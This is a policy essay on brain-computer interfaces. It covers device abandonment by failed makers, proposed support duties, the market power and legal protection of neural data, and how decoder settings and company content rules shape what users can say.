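Second Sight's Argus II gave crude artificial sight to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a portable processor, which reduced them to a pattern for 60 electrodes in the eye. The EU approved the device in March 2011, and the US did so in February 2013 under its humanitarian exemption for rare conditions (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, *Orphan medical devices*, 2026). More than 350 people received the implant.

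In July 2019 Second Sight wrote to users that it would stop making its Argus II eye implant but would keep supporting it for years. The following March it ran out of money and announced that it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, as Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants* reports. It did not tell users what had happened. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that some found out only when they had a medical problem and nobody answered the phone. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, learned from his vision therapist that she had just lost her job and that the upgrade was not coming. Later, when his doctor wanted to check for a possible brain tumour, he could not find out whether an MRI scan was safe with the implant.

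Working implants continued to function, but nobody could repair the part inside the eye. Second Sight had a small stock of spare glasses and processors, but wrote to all its users about it only after Strickland and Harris began asking questions. The company eventually merged with Nano Precision Medical, a developer of drug implants, to form Vivani Medical. According to Akodad and colleagues, users had no assured support from 2020 to 2023, after which limited help resumed from the remaining stock.

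No one knows how many people lost their artificial sight because they couldn't get a part. In 2022, Harris could not even say how many still had the implant, since some had had it removed after it failed or disappointed them. At the time, five people also had Orion, Second Sight's experimental brain implant, and its future was just as unclear.

NeuroVista's users lost the device itself. Rita Leggett, who had lived with epilepsy since birth, received her implant in November 2010. When it warned her of a seizure, she had time to take medication, and the seizure did not come. NeuroVista spent $70 million developing and testing the technology but could not find further investors and closed in 2013. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant for as long as they could. It had to be removed because the company would no longer be there to help if a battery ran down, a lead broke or the site became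 infected. She received no counselling, and six years after the operation she wept when Kenneally asked about the device. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with her over six years and reports lasting trauma from the implant's removal.

Her reaction is the strongest on record from that trial. Of the six participants interviewed for *Embodiment and Estrangement*, four described a greater sense of control over their daily lives and only one felt fused with the device. The device predicted seizures very well for just three of the ten people who completed the trial. Another participant, Hannah Galvin, hated the warnings, which flashed for as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, and was glad to be rid of the device. Little is known about how removal affected the participants who gave no interviews.

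Synchron's case is still unfolding, and so far it is much milder. In November 2026, WIRED reported that trial centres had stopped enrolling people for the second version of Synchron's implant, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Synchron confirmed the pause, saying that the device's lead had performed poorly, that it had found no safety problem, and that the decision was its own and not the FDA's. Enrolment will resume once the hardware is better, but the company gave no date. It is also cutting jobs and building a team in San Diego to work on the lead and on a different device that will reach beyond the blood vessels.

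Synchron is still in business and nobody has reported that it withdrew support from anyone, so none of this amounts to abandonment. But some participants already have the second version, and Synchron's statement, as Infobae relays it, did not cover how well their implants work or whether they will be offered the improved lead, which could require another operation.

### Paying for continued support

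Second Sight and NeuroVista failed their users because they ran out of money, and bankruptcy can harm users as surely as monopoly can. Breaking up a dominant implant maker might lower prices for new patients. But existing users would depend just as much on whichever successor took over their device, and a smaller company would be more likely to go bankrupt.

The law currently does little about this. Akodad and colleagues found that neither the EU nor the United States requires the maker of a device for a rare condition to keep supplying it, although the EU requires six months' notice of withdrawal. They call this a hold-up problem, in which the company can withdraw a device once it stops being profitable, even though patients cannot easily give it up. They propose compulsory "exit insurance".

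A fund set aside in advance would have helped Second Sight's users a great deal, because the company promised continued support but ran out of money eight months later. An independent trustee would have to hold the fund, or creditors could claim it. The idea has a precedent in US law, which has since 1977 required coal companies to post bonds for restoring mined land. The sums may be modest for small trials. Supporting the few people whom NeuroVista's device clearly helped would probably have cost a small fraction of the $70 million already spent.

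Commercial insurance looks harder to arrange than a fund, because all of a maker's users need help at once when it fails, and there are too few makers to spread the risk widely. Neither could pay for components that are no longer made, so companies would also have to stockpile parts.

A fund could also reduce lock-in by paying for people to change implants. In the invented example, this cuts the highest extra charge from $13,900 to $3,500 a year, more than any other measure in the table. But it would also encourage operations with no medical purpose, which is a good reason to limit the payments to people whose device has failed or whose maker has treated them badly.

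### Duties after a trial ends

For now, most BCI users are trial participants, and their claim to continued support rests mainly on research ethics. Under guidelines from the World Health Organization and CIOMS, an international council on medical research, sponsors should plan for continued access to treatments that have shown significant benefit. Sponsors often don't follow this guidance. *The ethics of explantation* describes a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression in which people who had improved could keep the implant only if they paid for it or found a charitable donor. The trial did cover removal or a rechargeable battery, which most sponsors of brain-implant trials do not. US insurers may refuse to pay for maintenance because the use is experimental, according to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*.

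The bioethicist Joseph Fins argues that once investigators and sponsors implant someone, they have a duty to provide that person's care and pay for it. Developers are divided on this. In interviews for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one called the lack of support after early trials a grey area, because participants hear many times that they may not benefit and still agree to take part. Another recalled how shocked a paralyzed participant was at having to give up a BCI-controlled exoskeleton after long, intensive training.

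In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) respond to the argument from consent. They argue that nobody can know before surgery what living with an implant will be like, so an early agreement to removal should not settle the question once the person has come to depend on the device. They propose asking for consent again at intervals, and treating a decision to leave a study as separate from a decision to have the implant removed. This seems right where the implant works and somebody can maintain it, but it would not have saved Leggett's implant, which nobody could have serviced if she had refused removal.

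An unlimited duty to support implants would be a mistake, because universities and small companies would run fewer trials if each participant brought a lifelong liability, and people with few treatments would lose most from that. A consensus definition of abandonment in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* suggests a reasonable limit. The definition includes failure to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime. Whether a failed trial counts as abandonment depends on its circumstances. Experimental implants have no labelled lifetime, but a regulator could require the sponsor to state one. Paradromics, for instance, plans to follow its first participant for six years, so six years of support would be an obvious minimum.

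Regulators could also require sponsors to publish the plan before anyone has surgery, which would cost them almost nothing. After Neuralink's first human operation, the bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Jonathan Moreno complained in The Hastings Center's *The Neuralink Patient Behind the Musk* that the public knew of no arrangement for removing the device if something went wrong or the participant wanted to stop.

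### Escrow, repair and open standards

Anyone who took over support for a failed company's implants would need technical knowledge as well as money. Under an escrow agreement, the maker deposits its source code, designs, test records and software keys with an independent custodian, who releases them if the maker closes or stops providing support. Businesses that rely on specialist software already use such agreements.

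Escrow would have solved some of Second Sight's problems cheaply. A custodian could have given Doerr's doctors the safety information they needed about MRI scans, and another company could have used the designs for the glasses and processor to make replacements. The implant in the eye would still have been beyond repair. A deposit also goes out of date unless the maker adds every software update, and any new supplier would need trained engineers and probably the FDA's permission before changing anything. The keys should go only to a vetted successor, because anyone who held them might be able to alter the software in someone's implant.

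The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data and technology, went further in eight recommendations it published in July 2026. It wants openness by default, with people able to take their trained neural profiles to new hardware and to find out how their devices are made so that they can repair them or connect them to other devices. To allow this, it suggests building openness into technical standards from the start and creating new exceptions to trade secret law. It also proposes patent pools or data trusts that patient communities would own.

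Two of the foundation's other recommendations bear on dependence. It calls for "objective liability" for all BCIs, which would make manufacturers liable for harm regardless of intent. It also argues against special laws for neurotechnology because, it says, competition law, consumer protection and interoperability standards have often worked better and are harder for industry lobbyists to shape.

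Liability would give a solvent company a reason to design carefully and keep supporting its products. A bankrupt company cannot pay damages, so liability would have done little for Second Sight's users without insurance to cover claims. General consumer law does not oblige a company to maintain a brain implant for ten years, so the rules for medical devices would need to include that obligation.

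A right to repair is most useful for the parts that stay outside the body. Colorado passed a law in 2022 that makes manufacturers of powered wheelchairs provide parts, software, tools and manuals to owners and independent repairers. A similar rule for BCIs could cover chargers, cameras and external processors, but it would not help with a broken thread in the cortex. Software is a harder case because a badly altered stimulator could injure someone, although a badly altered decoder might only make a cursor jump. Regulators could reasonably give independent repairers much more freedom with devices that only read brain activity.

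Interoperability, the ability of devices and software from different makers to work together, would do more to reduce users' dependence on the manufacturer. Pacemaker companies agreed on standard connectors decades ago, so a surgeon can usually attach one company's new pulse generator to another company's leads without removing the leads from the heart. A standard connector between a BCI's electrodes and its electronics would allow the same kind of replacement. Such a connector is difficult to build into a coin-sized implant with more than a thousand channels, and each added joint could fail.

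A standard for the wireless link is more promising because it adds no hardware. A second company could then write a decoder for an implant already in someone's head. The maker would have to publish the signal format and let approved software connect securely, and it would lose some of its power to charge for updates. Early standards can lock in bad designs, which is a concern while engineers are still comparing threads, films and mesh tubes, but the risk is smaller if the standard covers only the data leaving the implant and not the electrodes.

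Such a link would also make the foundation's portable neural profile much more useful. A profile might include the trained decoder, the recordings used to train it and the user's settings. If the user keeps the implant and changes only the software supplier, most of this should carry over. If the user changes implants, the new electrodes will pick up different cells, and the old decoder will fit them badly or not at all. In the invented example, even a perfect transfer would lower the highest extra charge only from $13,900 to $10,400 a year, because changing implants would still require surgery. For a headset, which needs no surgery, the right to a portable profile would remove most of the cost of leaving.

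## What neural data gives a company, and the laws that limit its use

Users who switch manufacturers may be able to take their trained profiles with them, but the old manufacturer keeps the decoder it improved with their recordings. If better decoders attract more users, and those users supply more recordings, one company could pull steadily ahead of the others. Neural data would then give that company market power as well as knowledge about its users. Most laws passed so far address what companies know about users rather than the market power they gain.

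### How recordings could entrench a leader

When people use a device, it sends recordings back to the company. Some recordings come with a label, such as the target a user was aiming at, so engineers can compare the decoder's output with what the user intended. They train the decoder on the pooled recordings until it makes fewer mistakes or needs less calibration for each new person. A device that works better should win more buyers, whose recordings then go into the next round of training.

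Neuralink has demonstrated the middle of this loop, as 50,000 hours of recordings made its decoders more stable. A newcomer with a few hundred hours might struggle to match that stability. Nobody has yet observed the last step in implants, because regulators and trial protocols still determine how many people receive one.

Headset makers already sell to the public, and some have begun training AI on their customers' recordings. Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, confirmed to the journal *Science* that it had trained a model on about 50,000 hours of recordings, according to *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of the journal's investigation. The total matches Neuralink's by coincidence, but Neuralink's threads sit beside individual cells, while a headband picks up the blurred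 activity of millions of cells through the skull.

The start-up Conduit, which wants to turn thoughts into text using non-invasive recordings, is betting that more data can make up for that blur. Bashkansky (2026), who joined the company in July as a founding researcher, explains its reasoning in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Speech recognition and language models improved mainly through more data and computing power, so Conduit expects brain decoding to do the same. It plans to collect far more recordings than any university has, and it uses headsets because few people want an implant.

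Bashkansky also describes how Conduit's results improve with more data. The company scores how close the model's prediction comes to what the person actually wrote, using numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. The score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of hours recorded:

score = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

Every tenfold increase in recordings therefore adds the same amount, b. Going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 takes 9,000 more hours, and the next equal improvement takes another 90,000.

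This counts against the idea that data alone will entrench a leader. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader has 100,000 hours and a newcomer has 10,000. The leader's score is higher by b. If each then collects another 90,000 hours, the leader has 190,000 and the newcomer 100,000, and the gap shrinks to 0.28b. To keep its full advantage, the leader would have to keep collecting ten times as many hours as the newcomer. It could do that with ten times as many users, so its advantage depends on whether users keep choosing it by that margin. They might, because a small improvement in the score could turn useless text into text that is usable but annoying.

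Conduit has not shown that the straight-line trend will continue. Bashkansky compares its present models to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote fluently but unreliably, and makes much bolder predictions. These are that by 2027 a headband will let Conduit's staff direct AI agents without deliberately forming words, that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to accept Conduit's encoded brain signals directly, and that by 2035 using an AI will feel like having a sixth sense. Bashkansky works for Conduit and calls these forecasts optimistic. The 2030 forecast matters most to concerns about concentrated power, because if the leading AI models all accepted one company's encoding, rival headset makers would have to copy it or ask permission to use it, however many recordings they had.

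The loop could also fail because a recording from one person is only a rough guide to another. People's brains are folded differently, and each implant sits beside different cells. Signals also drift over time, which makes old recordings less useful even for the person they came from.

Casey Harrell's UC Davis speech implant shows how much a decoder can do with a small amount of the user's own data. *Data for: An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that after 30 minutes of calibration, the decoder got 99.6 percent of words right from a vocabulary of 50. After another 1.4 hours of training, it got 90.2 percent right from a vocabulary of 125,000, and with more data it reached 97.5 percent. A new company with a good implant could have served him without an archive of 50,000 hours.

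Public recordings can also help newcomers improve on the work of established research groups. *Efficient end-to-end brain-to-text decoding* (Roth, 2026), a student thesis from Vienna's technical university, reports a word error rate of 10.33 percent on a public benchmark of implant recordings, compared with 11.06 percent for the best earlier system of the same type. Roth combined an existing speech-recognition model with training on recordings from both people and mice.

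On this evidence, the loop looks stronger for headsets than for implants that decode attempted speech. A large archive helps a headset more because the headset's signal is weak, but headset users can switch to a rival without surgery. Switching is much harder for implant users, and the implant maker may need much less data to keep them satisfied. Neuralink's progress on recalibration is the main reason to think large archives will also matter for implants.

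### What decoders can and cannot recover

Implants can now recover most of what a cooperative person tries to say, but inner speech is harder to decode. In 2025 a Stanford-led team asked people with implants to imagine speaking sentences and decoded them with up to 74 percent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The participants were imagining sentences on request, which is far easier to decode than everyday thoughts. Still, the researchers found traces of unprompted inner speech, such as silent counting. That was a good reason to add a safeguard they also tested, an imagined password that switched the decoder on, which the system recognized more than 98 percent of the time.

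Results from recordings made outside the skull are much weaker. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones report that earlier attempts to transcribe speech this way had not beaten chance on standard measures. Their system did, and its score on a common measure of overlap between decoded and true text was 1.4 to 2.6 times the previous level. But that level was so low that the system is still too unreliable for conversation.

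Decoding what people type has worked better, but with equipment they couldn't wear at home. Meta trained the second version of Brain2Qwerty on about 22,000 sentences that volunteers typed while a magnetoencephalography machine recorded their brain activity. The first version, from 2025, got about a third of characters wrong with such a machine and about two-thirds wrong with electroencephalography (EEG), the scalp method that consumer headsets use. The second version also uses a language model to fill gaps from context, which makes the output more readable, but some of the words in a fluent sentence may not have come from the brain recording.

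Consumer headsets have a handful of EEG sensors, which can pick up patterns linked to sleep or attention. As the Open Knowledge Foundation explains, companies can try to infer stress or emotion from these patterns, often by combining them with heart rate, eye movements and behaviour, but they cannot detect the content of a thought or memory.

Privacy campaigners have sometimes blurred the difference between what hospital-type scanners and consumer devices can decode. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), a report for the Neurorights Foundation, says that non-invasive devices can already decode human thoughts and images. The best-known results of that kind came from volunteers who spent many hours in hospital-type scanners, so they provide little evidence about what a $300 headband can decode.

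The recordings can still be sensitive. Abnormal EEG patterns can reveal epilepsy, and a company that recorded someone's attention levels could later run different software on the same files to look for disease. Genser and colleagues estimate that a typical consumer device might need only one ten-thousandth of the information it records. They give no measurements for particular products, but if the estimate is even roughly right, companies hold a lot of data whose future value nobody knows.

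A wrong inference can also give an organization power over someone. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes a Chinese power company where managers reportedly sent workers home or removed them from critical posts because sensors in the workers' hats had triggered a warning. A worker sent home loses the shift even if the sensors were wrong, and may have no way to challenge the reading.

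### What headset makers allow themselves

Genser and colleagues studied what consumer companies permitted themselves to do with neural data. They searched the internet for non-medical devices that recorded this data and that anyone could buy, and found 30 companies selling them. They collected the companies' privacy policies and user agreements, wrote to each company up to three times for missing documents, and received replies from 11. Two researchers coded each document separately, and a third settled disagreements. The team then compared the results with six international data-protection standards, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

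| What the policy documents contained | Companies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| An explicit mention of neural data | 13 |
| Permission to share personal information with third parties | 20 |
| A statement that the company does not sell data | 4 |
| A provision for complying with legal requests from authorities | 17 |
| A right for users to delete their data | 14 |
| Any mention of encryption | 6 |

The finding that people quote most often is that 29 of the 30 companies can share data. It combines the 20 that reserved this right with nine whose documents were unclear, eight of which had policies that covered only visits to their websites. Treating silence as permission is a reasonable warning to customers, but it does not show that those nine companies share anything. The editorial *Tech oligarchs on the brain* credits only one company with restricting resale, when four told customers that they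 did not sell data. (One company ruled out sharing it at all.)

The review has other limits, some of which it acknowledges. It examined documents and made no claims about how companies behave. Many policies left unclear whether "personal information" included brain recordings. The Neurorights Foundation also campaigns for regulation, although anyone can check most of the review's counts against the policies. Above all, the sample contains no implant makers, so the review cannot show what Neuralink does with its participants' recordings.

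*Science* returned to the subject in 2026 and examined 57 companies. Four had no privacy policy and another 11 had policies covering only their websites, according to Mediafax. Together they make up about 26 percent, almost the same share that lacked a relevant policy in 2024. The samples differ, but there is little sign that the industry has improved on its own. Interaxon's policy had not plainly stated that users' recordings might train AI, and the company changed it only after reporters asked. Emotiv, an American headset maker, also clarified its policy to say that it trains on anonymized data with the user's consent.

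### How governments could obtain the recordings

Police or prosecutors who want someone's neural data may be able to get it by serving a legal demand on a company that already stores it, and the user may not find out until much later. None of the 30 companies in the Foundation's review promised to resist such demands. The genetic-testing company 23andMe, by comparison, told its customers that it would use every practical legal means to resist them.

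American investigators can often obtain business records with a subpoena, which is easier to get than a search warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A court could extend that reasoning to neural data, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

The UN Secretary-General also warned in an October 2026 report to the General Assembly that courts could trust the recordings too much, according to dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits*. Recordings from a gaming or wellness headset might be used as evidence of what someone intended or whether they were telling the truth.

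Alegre's *The United Nations Has Sounded the Alarm on Mind-Reading Tech* discusses Aditi Sharma, whom an Indian court convicted of murder in 2008 after a brain test supposedly showed she had direct knowledge of the crime. The courts later released her on bail pending appeal, and in 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled against forcing such tests on suspects. Investigators had recorded Sharma's brain activity specifically for the test. Data from a headset would be even harder to interpret, since nobody would have controlled what the wearer was doing at the time.

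The surest protection is for the company to have no recordings it can read. If the device decodes signals itself and discards them, or if only the user holds the encryption key, anyone who demands data from the company will get very little. These designs also deprive the company of data for training better decoders, so a company that wants to improve its decoders has a strong reason to avoid them. Whether governments could use such archives to watch whole populations depends on how many people wear the devices.

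### The law in late 2026

Neurorights are proposed legal rights that protect mental privacy, identity, free will and related interests from neurotechnology. In 2017, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed new human rights for the mind, and a group including the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste made related proposals in *Nature*. Yuste later co-founded the Neurorights Foundation.

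In October 2021, Chile became the first country to add protections for neural data to its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, but leaves the detailed prohibitions to them.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped promote the amendment, brought the first important case. He had bought an Emotiv headset and used it with a free licence, which did not let him export his recordings. Emotiv kept them on its servers. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine whether the device complied with the law. Rulings in Chile bind only the parties to the case, so this one imposed no direct duty on other companies.

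In the United States, states have done most of the legislating on neural data. Five had passed laws by July 2026, and a Delaware bill was awaiting the governor's signature, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. The governor signed it in September.

| State | In force | Whom it binds | Main limit on neural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Companies under the state's general privacy act | No use without consent, but only for data meant to identify people |
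| California | January 2025 | Businesses large enough to fall under its privacy act | Users can have data deleted and restrict some uses |
| Montana | October 2025 | Companies under its genetic-privacy act | No collection without consent, and a further choice before disclosure |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Any company handling sensitive data | No use or sale without consent |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Mainly companies with data on 10,000 residents | No use beyond what the disclosed purpose reasonably requires, and no sale unless a service the user requested strictly requires it |
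| Vermont | January 2028 | Mainly companies with sensitive data on 3,000 residents | No use beyond what the original purpose reasonably requires |

The details of the state laws matter more than the number of states that have them. Colorado's definition, quoted in Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, covers neural data that a company uses or intends to use for identification, so it might not cover a headset maker that measured attention and never tried to identify anyone from the signals. Connecticut requires companies to tell users whether they will use personal data to train large language models, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. Delaware requires both consent and strict necessity before a sale, and the company must keep a record of the consent for five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

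Vermont and Delaware also limit what a company may do with the data it keeps, and consent alone is not enough under either law. In Vermont, the use must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the company collected the data, so a maker of meditation headbands could not simply turn the recordings into advertising profiles. Delaware's test is similar but refers to the purposes the company disclosed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises such companies, says the Vermont law leaves open whether training the company's own AI on users' recordings counts as necessary. Cooley thinks there is a credible argument that it does if the AI improves the same product. Only Vermont's attorney general can enforce the Vermont law, so users cannot sue under it.

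Vermont passed a separate law in May that recognizes rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorized manipulation of brain activity. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) creates no duties or penalties for companies under these rights. An advisory council is to recommend protections by January 2027.

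These state laws barely apply to implant makers. If Neuralink reached its target of 20,000 implants a year, all in the United States and spread evenly by population, it would gain fewer than 40 users a year in Vermont, where the threshold is 3,000. Vermont also exempts health information already protected by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA binds hospitals and insurers but usually not a company sponsoring a trial, which receives recordings under an authorization the participant has signed. For Neuralink's participants, the consent form probably limits the company's use of their data more than any neural-data statute does.

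From January 2027, California employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotional states, except for safety and some federal requirements. The fine is at most $500 per violation, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). A large employer could easily afford a few such fines. The safety exception would probably cover the fatigue-detecting headbands that trucking and mining companies use.

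No comprehensive federal privacy law fills the gaps between state laws. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive handling of neural data, but only case by case, and that it cannot directly regulate medical devices. The MIND Act, which Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study how companies collect and use neural data and related information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025). The study could lead to national rules, but the bill calls only for research and recommendations and would not itself stop a company from selling neural recordings.

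UNESCO adopted the first worldwide ethical standard on neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity or using it on children without a medical reason. The standard is addressed to governments but isn't binding, so each country can decide whether to turn it into law.

The EU has no separate category for neural data, a gap that Head Topics' *Neurodatos* criticizes, but the EU's general rules are broader than most of the American ones. The GDPR applies to companies of any size, anywhere in the world, that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It requires a legal basis for using personal data and gives extra protection to health data, which would include many brain recordings. People can withdraw consent at any time and can often require a company to delete their data. Fines can reach 4 percent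 of a company's worldwide turnover.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bars AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. EU medical-device law covers implants and some non-medical brain stimulators, but it mostly concerns safety and performance. Jotterand and colleagues consider all this insufficient. They want the EU to treat therapy and enhancement differently in law, and to consider adding neurorights and the related idea of "identity integrity" to its fundamental rights.

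### Whether the mind needs its own laws

Critics of neurorights agree that brain recordings need protection but say the necessary rights already exist. In 2022 the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued that the Neurorights Foundation's proposals would inflate the list of human rights and treat the brain as more exceptional than it is. International law already protects privacy and treats freedom of thought as absolute, so governments cannot justify limiting it even in an emergency. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects mental integrity. If legislators declare a new right to mental privacy, a company might argue that the existing right to privacy never covered the mind.

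Girardi's case gives the critics some support. He won the deletion of his recordings, which someone in the EU could probably have obtained under the GDPR without a constitutional amendment. The amendment may have made the Chilean court more willing to act, but it is hard to tell how much.

Existing rights have a weakness too, because hardly anyone has worked out what they require. Alegre notes that the UN Human Rights Committee last issued guidance on freedom of thought in 1993, and calls for a new version that would name unacceptable uses of brain data. Updating the guidance would be quicker than agreeing on a new treaty. But human rights, old or new, mainly bind governments, so they usually affect a headset company only after a legislature or court has turned them into duties with penalties.

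The Open Knowledge Foundation objects to specialized statutes for a different reason. Neural data laws depend on where the information came from, but a company can also infer stress or attention from a face, a voice or the way someone types. A law that restricts only headsets would let companies make the same inferences with a camera. The foundation would rather regulate attempts to infer mental states, whatever data they use. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for a similar approach because broad limits on collecting and reusing brain data could obstruct harmless basic research, while limits on particular uses would not.

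The objection is persuasive about inferences. California's workplace law already takes this approach in part, because its ban on inferring workers' emotions covers AI tools that watch faces as well as those that record brains. But rules on use are harder to enforce, because a company may run an improper analysis on its own servers with no outward sign, whereas an inspector can see whether employees are wearing headsets. The foundation itself wants governments to ban some BCI uses in advance in settings where people cannot realistically refuse, such as prisons, schools and workplaces. Those bans could be part of ordinary labour or education law, so they need not contradict the foundation's case against a special statute.

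### How far privacy law reaches a company's power

Most privacy rules apply when data leaves a company, but the feedback loop can run entirely inside it. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who advises legislators, made this point to Jefferson Public Radio when discussing a California proposal to ban the sale of neural data and other sensitive information. Workers in the industry had told her that their employers were deciding whether to charge properly for devices or sell them cheaply and profit from the data. She said a ban might settle the question for small companies, but would make no difference to a large company like Meta if it kept the data for its own uses, such as personalized advertising.

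California's legislature passed such a ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), he questioned the effects of removing consumers from the decision entirely and said the state budget did not cover the costs. If Farahany is right, the ban could also have widened the advantage of large companies, because a small headset maker would have lost a source of income while a company with its own advertising business would have carried on.

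Another gap is that Vermont's definition of a sale leaves out transfers to affiliated companies and transfers that form part of a merger. A buyer could therefore acquire years of recordings by acquiring the company that made them. Of the 30 companies in the Foundation's review, 12 told customers that their data might pass to a new owner in this way. Vermont's limits on what the data may be used for should still apply after the transfer, but fewer companies would hold the recordings.

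Consent also does little to limit a company when people depend on its device. Someone who needs an implant to speak may agree to almost any terms, while someone who wants a headband for meditation can refuse them and lose very little. Vermont's and Delaware's rules forbid unnecessary uses of neural data even when the user has consented, which protects the person with the implant better than another consent form would.

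Deletion is similarly limited, because a company can erase a person's recordings and keep the decoder it trained on them. Removing one person's contribution from a trained model is very difficult. The FTC has occasionally ordered companies to delete the models too. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built with improperly obtained pictures. Such an order removes the commercial advantage as well as the files. But if people's implants depend on the decoder, deleting it would harm them as well as the company, so a regulator would have to allow time for a replacement.

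Privacy law limits some of a company's power over users, especially its power to use what it learns about them for new purposes. It has much less effect on the company's market position, and can strengthen it by making recordings harder for newcomers to obtain. It also does not determine who may update or switch off a device.

Sharing recordings would help competition more. Legislators could require companies that receive public money to deposit some of their data, with participants' consent, in an archive open to other developers. Harrell's recordings show that this can work for implants. But sharing would put participants' privacy at risk. Genser and colleagues warn that brain recordings that cannot identify anyone today may become identifiable as archives grow and AI improves, and nobody can take back a file once other people have copied it. An archive could reduce the risk by letting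 approved developers train decoders on its own computers without downloading the recordings, although someone would still have to decide whom to approve.

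## Who decides what a brain device permits

Privacy law leaves most decisions about how a device behaves to its maker. These include how strongly a stimulator may act on the brain, how freely a speech decoder may guess at words, and what conduct will get a user's account suspended. When a company makes these decisions through contracts and technical design, for people who cannot easily negotiate or leave, it is practising private governance.

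### How a setting becomes a rule

A speech decoder usually combines two kinds of evidence: how well the brain signals fit a word, and how likely that word is in ordinary language, which a language model estimates. A common method gives each candidate word a score:

score = log P(signals | word) + λ × log P(word)

P(signals | word) is the probability of recording those signals if the user meant that word, and P(word) is the language model's estimate of how likely the word is. The decoder outputs the word with the highest score. Engineers choose λ, which sets how much weight the language model's estimate gets.

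Suppose, with invented figures, that a user tries to say an unusual surname. The signals fit the surname four times as well as a common word, but the language model rates the common word ten times as likely. If λ, the weight given to the language model, is 1, the device outputs the common word. If λ is 0.5, the common word's tenfold advantage shrinks to about 3.2, and the device outputs the surname. Most users would probably want a high λ most of the time because it corrects many real errors. But it also makes unexpected things harder to say, and users who don't know the setting exists can't ask for it to be lowered.

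*Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), which concerns typing aids for people who cannot speak, recommends letting users control how much, if anything, the model contributes. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, treats a system that paraphrases or predicts the rest of a sentence as a co-author. It recommends that the interface distinguish words supported by brain signals from words the model inferred, and that users be able to opt out of the inferences. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes other safeguards, including a command to start speaking, a veto, and a chance to approve the text before the voice reads it out.

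Doctors normally set the range within which a patient can adjust a deep brain stimulator. In 2012, doctors in Germany described a man with a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who asked for a higher setting because it made him happier. They refused, but he could at least argue with them or ask another clinic. If the manufacturer had built the same limit into its software, it would have applied to every user, and his doctors could not have raised it.

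Contracts can be just as restrictive. Joyce Esser, who has motor neuron disease, types sentences for an AI clone of her former voice, made by ElevenLabs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025) quotes an MIT Technology Review report that ElevenLabs warned her about inappropriate language and then banned her after she used the clone to tell someone to get their "arse in gear" and mentioned her knickers. Vice's *Disabled Woman's AI Voice Clone Was Banned* reports that a company representative had told her the day before the ban that the warning would be dismissed. ElevenLabs apologized and restored her account after she complained, but she never learned exactly why she had lost it.

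Esser does not have an implant, but implant users may rely on similar software. Geekweek's *Pierwszy taki implant mózgowy od Elona Muska*, a Polish report, describes Terry, the third participant in Neuralink's speech trial. The implant decodes the words he imagines, and Grok Voice, from Musk's AI company xAI, speaks them in a voice modelled on recordings from before his illness. Geekweek mentions no case of Grok Voice refusing to speak his words. Still, a rule written for a voice model's general users could limit what a paralyzed person can say aloud.

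A filter is much less troubling if the user chose it. *I, Robot?* (2025), an account of building a personal AI speech aid, describes how its lead author removed swearing and dark humour from the model's training data. He did not trust the model to use them well, so he kept those remarks for himself. Both his model and Esser's clone had limits on bad language, but he had chosen his model's limits and could change them.

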